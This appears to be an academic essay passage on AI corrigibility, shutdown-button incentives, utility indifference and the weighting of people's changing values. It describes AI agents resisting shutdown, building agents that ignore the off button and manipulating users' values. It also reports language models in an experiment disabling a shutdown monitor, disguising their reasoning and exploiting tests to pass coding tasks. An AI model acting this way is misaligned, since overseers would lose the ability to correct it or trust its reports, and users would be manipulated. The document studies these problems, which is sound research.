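The agent that does better learns from a counterfactual question, and the same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose instructions are in an envelope. If someone wrote the instructions an hour ago, the agent cannot influence them. If the instructions are whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write them itself. But if they are whatever someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a message, because its message is no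 evidence of what that person would have written.

This requires designers to specify in advance whose answer counts, under what conditions, and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who expect to make mistakes may still want to be able to modify the process during that time.

### Whose values, at what time

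An agent that learns values from people might also change the people. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent that tries to maximise how highly people rate their lives, and so performs brain surgery that makes them give high ratings whatever happens. The book's remedy is a utility function with three arguments, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′):

- *h*ₘ is the history from which the agent learned its model of the world, including its model of people.
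- *h*ₓ is the history up to the moment whose people do the judging.
- *h*′ is the possible future that they judge.

To compute a rating, the agent simulates a person as they would be at the end of *h*ₓ. It lets the simulated person explore images and sounds of the world at the end of *h*′, then asks them to rate it between 0 and 1. The utility of the future is the average of everyone's ratings. The limits of 0 and 1 give each person the same maximum influence, somewhat like one vote each.

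Suppose Ana would rate a future with reliable deliveries at 0.7. The robot could instead alter her so that she rated everything at 1, but today's Ana would rate that future at 0.1. If *h*ₓ equals *h*′, the altered Ana rates the future in which she is altered, and the robot alters her because 1 is more than 0.7. If *h*ₓ equals *h*ₘ, today's Ana rates both futures, and the robot does not alter her because 0.1 is less than 0.7.

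The acting agent uses *h*ₘ for both arguments. A separate agent builds the model beforehand by observing people, and its only action is to report the model. The values the acting agent uses are therefore fixed before it acts, so it cannot change them.

Whether the ratings would be good is less clear. A simulated person explores only a short period at the end of each future, so they might miss something terrible they did not think to look for. Using a fixed date also preserves people's mistakes from that time. Hibbard makes *h*ₓ a separate argument so that a later design can move it forward as humanity changes, but by then the agent could have influenced the people who do the judging.

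### Utility indifference

Some corrections replace the agent's utility function, so the agent needs a reason not to interfere with them. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives its makers do not fully know, with a person ready to detonate explosives if it misbehaves. The threat may not work, because the AI could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

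Suppose the robot expects a utility of 8 if nobody corrects it, and 3 by its new function if someone does. With a 40 per cent chance of correction, its expected utility is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so it would give up to 2 units of utility to prevent the correction. If the designer adds a bonus of 5 whenever a correction happens, the robot expects 8 in both cases and gains nothing by preventing it.

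The bonus has to be the right size. With a bonus of only 4, the robot would still give up as much as 0.4 to prevent the correction, while with a bonus of 7 it would give up as much as 1.2 to make sure it happened. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results for an agent with a shutdown button. They consider too large a bonus potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own button might do harm to make its programmers press it.

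A fixed bonus also goes out of date. If good news raises the robot's uncorrected prospects from 8 to 20, the bonus has to rise to 17. Soares and colleagues therefore calculate the bonus from the agent's own expectations. Let *U*_N be its normal utility function and *U*_S a function that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a) if someone presses it

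where *a* is the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press, and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The bonus solves the problem of comparing two utility functions that have no common scale. If the designer doubles every score in the new function, the robot's score rises from 3 to 6, but the bonus falls from 5 to 2, so the total is still 8.

### What indifference achieves

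Soares and colleagues list five requirements for the combined function. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
3. have no incentive to cause it;
4. build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximise its normal utility function.

They test indifference in a model where the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. After a press, the agent maximises the shutdown function, because the bonus depends only on its first action and can't affect its choice of the second. For its first action, it chooses whichever action a has the highest E[U_N | no press, a]. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal function and is certain that nobody will press the button, so it gives up nothing to make a press more or less likely.

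But an agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose the robot is writing software for some automatic carts. Carts that ignore the button work slightly faster, but would be a disaster in a shutdown:

| Carts | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown function's value after a press | Bonus | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
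| Ignore the button | 8.01 | −100 | 108.01 | 8.01 |

The bonus compensates the robot for the disaster, so it builds carts that ignore the button, violating the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. For the same reason, if the cable to the button frays and repairing it would lower the robot's normal utility by 0.01, the robot does not repair it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives as one condition for a successful switch that the AI should want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself. This version of indifference does not meet that condition.

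The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give it a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press, a] is 10, and the agent builds the arm even though the coin still lands tails half the time. For the same reason, the agent would remove a device that pressed the button after heads. An agent that expected its programmers to shut it down after some success would have an incentive to change the programmers.

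Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, since the arm does not cause the coin to land heads. They expect the cart problem to be harder, because indifference works by compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown. They also note that nobody has defined shutdown well enough for an agent that is constructing a building and might endanger people if it stopped its machinery at once.

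Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, builds a safety layer from indifference methods and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes those where other forces may be strong enough to break the safety features. Unlike the robot with the frayed cable, his agents develop an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), he uses such a layer to let people improve a flawed utility function in stages, though he does not claim that this removes every danger created by human mistakes. Hudson objects that the approach has trouble when the agent's world model includes the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

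### When an agent prefers to avoid the button

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines, gives general conditions under which an agent interferes with its button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The theorem has six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
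2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better gamble.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between two gambles that it finds equally good.
5. It predicts its own later choices and plans around them.
6. It doesn't care in itself whether it interferes with the button, only about what follows.

If such an agent prefers what it would get without a button press to what it would get after one, it reliably tries to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it tries to cause one. For example, if the agent values the outcome without a press at 8 and the outcome after one at 3, and the chance of a press is 40 per cent, leaving the button alone is worth 6. Reducing the chance to 10 per cent is worth 7.5, and raising it to 90 per cent is worth 3.5. The theorem does not apply to an indifferent agent, because it has neither preference.

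*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting but drops it on request. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but this preference can depend on whether its owner has asked it to drop the thing. A robot might likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. This would explain why it obeys a request, but it might still prevent the request from reaching it.

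Another response is to reject the sixth assumption and make the agent dislike interfering with correction. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of penalising interference. An agent that still gains by avoiding correction will search for ways to do so that the definition of interference does not cover, and they consider that search dangerous even if it fails.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

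Hudson's corrigibility transformation is meant to remove the incentive to interfere with updates by letting the agent freely refuse them, so that it has no reason to spend resources on preventing them. The designer rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused updates, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting them.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target but may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can go directly, or first make a detour to disable the requests. With illustrative values and a δ of 0.1, the options compare as follows:

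| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse updates | 7 | 7 |
| Disable requests first, accept updates | 7 | 7.1 |

The agent now goes directly and accepts any shutdown request. It considers only the reward for its present action, which the designer gives before the action takes effect. Consequences affect its choice only because the reward includes a prediction of them.

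Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the designated channels. The main theorem shows that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal does not itself value having a particular goal. If the outcomes of an action also don't depend on which goal the agent has, the agent does as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation, up to the first update request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Hudson's theorem is a counterexample under its own assumptions, although a designer still has to obtain accurate predictions.

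The transformation also avoids the coin problem. If the agent refuses updates, an arm that presses the button after tails has no effect on the agent's utility, so building the arm is worth at most 5, which is what watching is worth. This is close to the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested.

However, the robot still does not repair the frayed cable. If the robot refused updates, repairing the cable would lower its normal utility from 8 to 7.99, so the transformed reward is also 0.01 lower. Hudson's definition of corrigibility does not require repairs. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation does not discourage the robot from blocking updates when doing so loses it no utility, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel always loses it some.

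An extension addresses the problem of the carts by letting the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates as well as to itself, and by giving it a large penalty for creating agents that would not accept correction. Hudson proves that this works if the designer already knows which actions create such agents, which is a strong assumption when the agent can write its own software.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When their goal was only to pass and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per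 cent. The models still cheated on 92 per cent of tasks, as expected, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction but does not improve its original goal.

These results are encouraging, but a prompt may only clarify what the user wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an earlier experiment in which some models avoided a shutdown script. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated this avoidance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Hudson expects training on transformed rewards to make the desired behaviour more robust, but has not yet tested this on language models.

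### Ranked safety goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives safety goals so much weight that the agent's task can never outweigh them. Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across a class of environments. In these environments, shutting down earns zero forever, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one. The proof assumes that the agent counts rewritten rewards as gains, which a realistic agent would not do.

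Nayebi's agent has five utility functions. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Suppose waiting has a weight of 1.5 and the task a weight of 0.01, and the task's utility lies between −10 and 10. The task result can then change the weighted total by at most 0.2, while acting without approval changes the waiting score from 1 to −1 and lowers the total by 3.

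Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. Because the agent values a working switch directly, this approach could supply the incentive that indifference lacks. It does not guarantee good results, since a person may approve something harmful. Nayebi also proves that neither accepting correction nor benefiting people implies the other.

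Nayebi bounds the probability that, over several rounds, an agent with imperfectly learned functions will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The bound holds only under very restrictive conditions. Let *M* be the sum of the four safety weights plus the most that the task can contribute. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. One of these margins is smaller than the lowest safety weight, while *M* is more than four times that weight. The conditions can therefore all hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent cares very little about anything beyond the present step. The bound also multiplies the learning error by a factor that grows with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this factor is about 1.1 billion, so the guarantee is useful only if the functions are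 learned almost perfectly.

An attacker could rewrite even a soundly designed agent. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the requirements. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when a chosen program halts, so a perfect safety test would also solve the halting problem. An inspector can efficiently check any agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but an agent that passes could still misbehave later.

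## Giving weight to the utility functions held at other times

A realistic agent judges its whole future by the utility function it has now. Several philosophers think that a person's choices should also reflect the values they had in the past or will have later. For instance, Bricker (1980) suggests in *Prudence* that a prudent person always acts in the way that best reconciles and fulfils the desires of their whole life. Anyone who holds such a view has to decide how much each set of values counts and how to compare them.

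### A promise to an earlier self

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. The man is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

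Suppose he does lose them, asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise. Most of us believe that the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit allows for exceptions when something clouds that person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for cigarettes after making a friend promise to withhold them. But the husband is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that if his wife still feels bound, it is because she made her promise to the young man she married, and the middle-aged man is only his later self.

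Parfit supports this with a theory of personal identity that he calls the Complex View. On this theory, a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit compares this to the survival of a nation. It may be unclear whether the same nation existed before and after the Norman Conquest, but once we know what changed, there is nothing left to discover. When the connections within a life are weak, we may describe it as the life of successive selves. Parfit claims only that this theory makes the wife's belief more plausible.

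If the older man is to some degree someone else, it is also less clear that the young man may give away the older man's land. Parfit finds it plausible that people who make promises can bind only their present selves. The model of a realistic agent does not settle what the wife should do either, because both men behave as realistic agents would. The young man protects his goal with a legal document, and the older man tries to undo it.

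### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Peter Hammond used the example of a potential addict to compare ways of planning for a change in preferences. The addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, but after trying it will prefer to continue. We can give the three possible courses these utilities:

| Course | Function before trying the drug | Function after trying it |
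|---|---|---|
| Try it, then stop | 10 | 5 |
| Never try it | 6 | 2 |
| Try it, then continue | 0 | 8 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. It tries the drug, intending to stop, but then continues because its new function assigns 8 to continuing and 5 to stopping. This is the worst result by its first function. A sophisticated chooser predicts that it would continue, so it compares 6 for never trying the drug with 0 for addiction, and never tries it. A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops because that was its plan, even though its new function assigns more utility to continuing.

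The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice by pointing to its results. In this example, both functions rank trying and stopping above never trying, by 10 to 6 and 5 to 2. The sophisticated chooser therefore misses an outcome that both its earlier and later selves prefer. It could get that outcome by paying a clinic to cut off its supply, but the resolute chooser gets it without paying. McClennen compared the selves to people who all gain by keeping an agreement.

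However, once the chooser has tried the drug, stopping would lower its utility by 3 according to its present function, and it has already benefited from the agreement. Someone who thinks that reasons for action come only from present preferences will see no reason to stop. The defence also doesn't cover every case. If the later function assigned stopping a utility of only 1, the later self would do worse under the plan than if the chooser had never tried the drug, so the plan would no longer benefit both selves.

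The ignorant agent resembles a naive chooser and the realistic agent resembles a sophisticated one, but the match is imperfect. People may choose naively because they don't foresee the change, whereas an ignorant agent can know exactly when its function will change and still make the same mistake. Economists also call choosers naive or sophisticated when only their discounting changes, as in Strotz's work. None of the agents in the earlier comparison is resolute, because each always acts on its current function. An ignorant agent plans as if it were resolute, and its plans would succeed if it kept to them.

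Foresight does not always change what an agent chooses. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated choice to produce the same consumption plan, one that an unchanging utility function could also represent. For example, suppose someone has 120 coins to spend over three days, and each day's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent. On any day, they give each later day half the weight of the present one.

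On the first day, a naive spender uses 60 coins and plans to use 30 on each of the other two days, but then uses 40 on the second day and leaves 20 for the third. A sophisticated spender foresees this change and still uses 60 on the first day, because with logarithmic utility the best amount to save does not depend on how the spender later divides it. A person with permanent weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the three days would also spend 60, 40 and 20.

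### A weighted sum of selves

Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all start from the function they have when they make the plan. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) instead gives weight to past, present and future functions. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour parenthood. He concluded that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values.

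He reaches this view partly by rejecting three others. The first denies that a person's utilities really change. The second uses a higher-order function that assigns a utility to having each possible utility function. The third holds that a single utility function is the true one, whatever the person values. If none of these works, the person faces the same problem as a committee whose members disagree, and can use methods from social choice theory, the study of group decisions.

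A committee could combine its members' rankings, but three selves could rank three careers in the same circular pattern as the directors who voted on projects X, Y and Z. Pettigrew combines utilities instead:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here *x* is an outcome, *u*ᵢ is the utility function of one self and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The person uses their present beliefs to calculate the expected value of *U* for each option, so a past self's values can count without its factual mistakes also counting.

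Suppose someone is choosing between a career in music and a career in law, and knows that their values will change in middle age whichever they choose. Their earlier self gives music a utility of 6 and law a utility of 2, while their later self gives music 1 and law 4. If each self's utilities have a weight of 1, music scores 6 + 1 = 7 and law scores 2 + 4 = 6, so the person should choose music.

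The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people that supports adding the utilities rather than combining them in some other way. The theorem assumes that every member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and that the group never goes against a preference that all its members share. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

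If a person combines the utilities of their earlier and later selves by a rule other than a sum, they may choose an option that both selves consider worse. Suppose they score each life by the lower of its two utilities, and must choose between a coin toss and a certain life. The toss leads either to a life worth 10 to the earlier self and 0 to the later one, or to a life worth 0 to the earlier self and 10 to the later one. The certain life is worth 4 to each. Both selves prefer the toss, from which each expects 5, but the person chooses the certain life because it scores 4 and both possible outcomes of the toss score 0.

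In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) regard Pettigrew's framework as a significant step forward, but point out that even reasonable weights may lead to inconsistent plans if the person reassesses the weights at every decision. Suppose the person always gives their present self a weight of 0.7 and their other self 0.3. At first P scores 4.5 and Q scores 2.6, but in middle age P scores 2.5 and Q scores 3.4, so the person trains as a musician and then switches to law. Giving each self a fixed weight would prevent this, just as giving each date a fixed weight prevents it in discounting.

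Carroll and colleagues also doubt that one can cleanly separate a self's weight from its utility function. The earlier self may assign a career in law a utility of 2 partly out of some sympathy for the later self who would enjoy it. Adding the later self's 4 would then count the same satisfaction twice.

### Lives that shape the judge

In the choice between music and law, the later self will have the same values whichever career the person picks. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers choices that determine which values the person will have. In his example, you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will prefer being unmarried, and if you stay unmarried, you will prefer being married. For illustration, let a positive utility mean that you are glad to lead a life and a negative one that you are sorry to:

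| Life | Your function if you marry | Your function if you stay unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 3 | 1 |
| Unmarried | 5 | −2 |

Whichever life you choose, you will rate the other more highly. Bykvist answers that your view of a life counts only if you hold it while leading that life. On this view, you should compare the 3 you would give marriage while married with the −2 you would give unmarried life while unmarried, and so get married. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with this solution in its broadest form.

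*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that two common assumptions lead to incoherence in such cases. The first is that your desires determine what is good for you, and the second is that your preferences determine what is better for you. By the first assumption, marriage would be good for you and unmarried life bad, so marriage must be better. But if you marry, you will prefer unmarried life, so by the second assumption unmarried life must be better. Like Bykvist, the paper proposes ignoring how you feel about lives you do not lead.

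Bykvist's rule gives no weight to values that would make you want to avoid becoming a certain kind of person. If a drug would make you delighted with any life, that delight would count strongly in favour of taking it, as it would for a hedonistic agent. Carroll and colleagues object that the rule relies on the judgement of future selves, which is questionable when somebody may have manipulated them. Pettigrew's sum reduces this problem by also counting the self who would object to the drug, but the drugged self's utility could still be large enough to outweigh the objection.

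### Finding a common scale

Pettigrew's sum and Bykvist's comparison both treat numbers from different utility functions as comparable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no basis for that comparison, because it fixes utilities only up to scale and zero point. In the career example, doubling the later self's numbers from 1 and 4 to 2 and 8 doesn't change that self's preferences. But P now scores 6 + 2 = 8 and Q scores 2 + 8 = 10, so the person should choose law instead of music.

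Adjusting the weights does not solve the problem, because doubling a self's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. Equal weights therefore have no definite meaning until the selves' utilities are measured on a common scale.

The zero point doesn't matter when the same later self evaluates both options. Adding 10 to both of the later self's utilities would give P 17 and Q 16, and music would still be ahead by 1. The zero point does matter in the marriage example, where each option brings a different self into existence. Adding 10 to every utility of the unmarried self would raise its −2 to 8, and Bykvist's rule would then favour staying unmarried. If we could establish that 0 marks the boundary between being glad and being sorry for both selves, we could say, even without a common unit, that the married life is better, because 3 is above the boundary and −2 is below it.

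One way to set a common scale is to give every function the same range, with 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. In the career example, this leads to a tie, since each self gives 1 to a different career and 0 to the other. The result also depends on what else is on the list, even if it is a career nobody would choose. Suppose we add a terrible career with a utility of −2 for the earlier self and 1 for the later one. The earlier self's scores for music and law become 1 and 0.5, and the later self's stay at 0 and 1, so law wins by 1.5 to 1. If the terrible career's utilities are instead 2 and −5, music wins by 1.67 to 1.

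Giving every utility function the same range also treats mild and strong preferences alike. A self who finds all careers almost equally good has as much influence as one who would be miserable in all but one. Defenders can reply that this is fair in the way that giving each person one vote is fair, but then the sum measures influence rather than how much each self stands to gain or lose.

Another method puts both selves' utilities on a common scale by using something whose importance has stayed the same. If avoiding a day of toothache is worth 1 on the earlier self's scale and 0.5 on the later self's, we could double the later self's numbers to match, and law would win. This assumes that a toothache matters equally to both selves, but a person whose values have changed may also have become more stoical, and we would already need a common scale to measure that.

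People seem able to use memory and imagination to compare roughly how much things matter to them at different times. Someone might remember how much music mattered to them at twenty and judge that law matters less to them now than music did then. This is some evidence that such comparisons make sense, although the person judging now may remember badly or be biased in favour of their present values.

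Asking each self to report its own numbers raises a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. If a self knows that the person will add up the numbers, it can exaggerate its own to get the outcome it prefers. The other self can respond with even larger numbers, and neither has a reason to stop.

### A person whose values an AI system can influence

Carroll and colleagues study these problems when one agent acts for another. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant is in a similar position to the Russian's wife, except that it can also influence what Alice wants. It might find that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well.

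Their model extends a Markov decision process by adding a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything about the person that affects how they evaluate events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The transition function gives the probabilities of both the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so the AI's actions can change how the person will judge later actions. The designer can score any step with any of the person's reward functions, including those the person doesn't have at that step, and must choose which to use.

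In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Action | Natural Bob | Conspiracy theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what the system should maximise. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts for three steps, the criteria give these totals, except that myopic reward counts a single step:

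| Criterion | What scores each step | Always do nothing | Always show | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's function at that step | 30 | 100 | Show |
| Final reward | Bob's function at the end | 30 | 300 | Show |
| Initial reward | Bob's function at the start | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The function Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
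| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's function at that step, with influence forbidden | 30 | Forbidden | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's present function, for the present step only | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | A function the designer selects: natural, or conspiracy theorist | 30, or −300 | −300, or 300 | Depends on the function |
| ParetoUD | Both functions separately | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Do nothing |

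Real-time reward corresponds to the hedonistic agent and final reward to the hindsight agent. Under real-time reward, showing Bob the first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, and showing him each of the next two gives 100. If there were only two steps, showing them would give a total of 0 and doing nothing would give 20, so a short horizon would protect Bob. A short horizon would not protect him under final reward, because even a single step of showing conspiracy theories gives 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

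ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"), the researchers' own proposal, allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system must choose an allowed policy that can't be made better according to one of these functions without becoming worse according to another. In Bob's case, natural Bob rates any conspiracy theory below doing nothing, so the system can only do nothing.

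Most of the criteria that protect Bob here fail elsewhere. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward would keep him one. Even if he returned to his natural state and no longer wanted to see conspiracy theories, the system would show them to him until he wanted them again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Maximising initial reward can also lead the system to change a person's values. In an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet, then keeps him writing even though he is unhappy at every step. A system that maximises natural shifts reward or myopic reward also encourages him to become one. Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves him alone, but it does so by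 choosing inaction, as it did with Bob.

We do not always want inaction. Suppose Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once a nudge has energised her, she assigns 100 to another nudge and −100 to being left alone. Bob's case has the same utilities, and the actions have the same effects, so any criterion that uses only this structure must treat both people the same way. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. One could object that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could represent every relevant difference in practice.

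A designer might instead include the cognitive state in the ordinary state and use a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once the designer has chosen a criterion, if each state also records the history. But the new reward function only encodes that criterion, so it doesn't help the designer choose one.

The problem of scale also returns. In a further example, a person has two reward functions, and both rate doing nothing above influence by 5:

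| Action | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influence the person | 0 | 20 |

The person starts with the first function, and influencing them gives them the second until the system next does nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns a real-time reward of 15. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences them even though both functions give a higher reward for doing nothing. If we subtract 20 from every number in the second function, its preferences stay the same, but the plan earns only 5 and the incentive disappears. A defender of real-time reward could say that the person is better off with the second function, but they would need evidence that the 20 extra units reflect a real difference in well-being.

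ParetoUD avoids the difficulty because it compares policies only within each function, so rescaling a function or moving its zero point does not affect the result. But it also lets any reachable function block a policy, even a function that the person would acquire only if the system manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues connect the criterion to Pettigrew's work on nudges, which are small interventions that institutions use to steer people's choices. Some writers consider a nudge legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards, but the nudge may have produced that approval. Pettigrew's stronger test requires approval both before and after, and ParetoUD extends this test to whole policies.

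Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight criteria either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. A designer has to either accept a system that often does nothing or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The paper's very simple examples show that each criterion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

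Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose implicitly how to weight the utility functions people hold at different times. Recommender systems that learn to maximise long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training language models on human ratings usually resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose values count.
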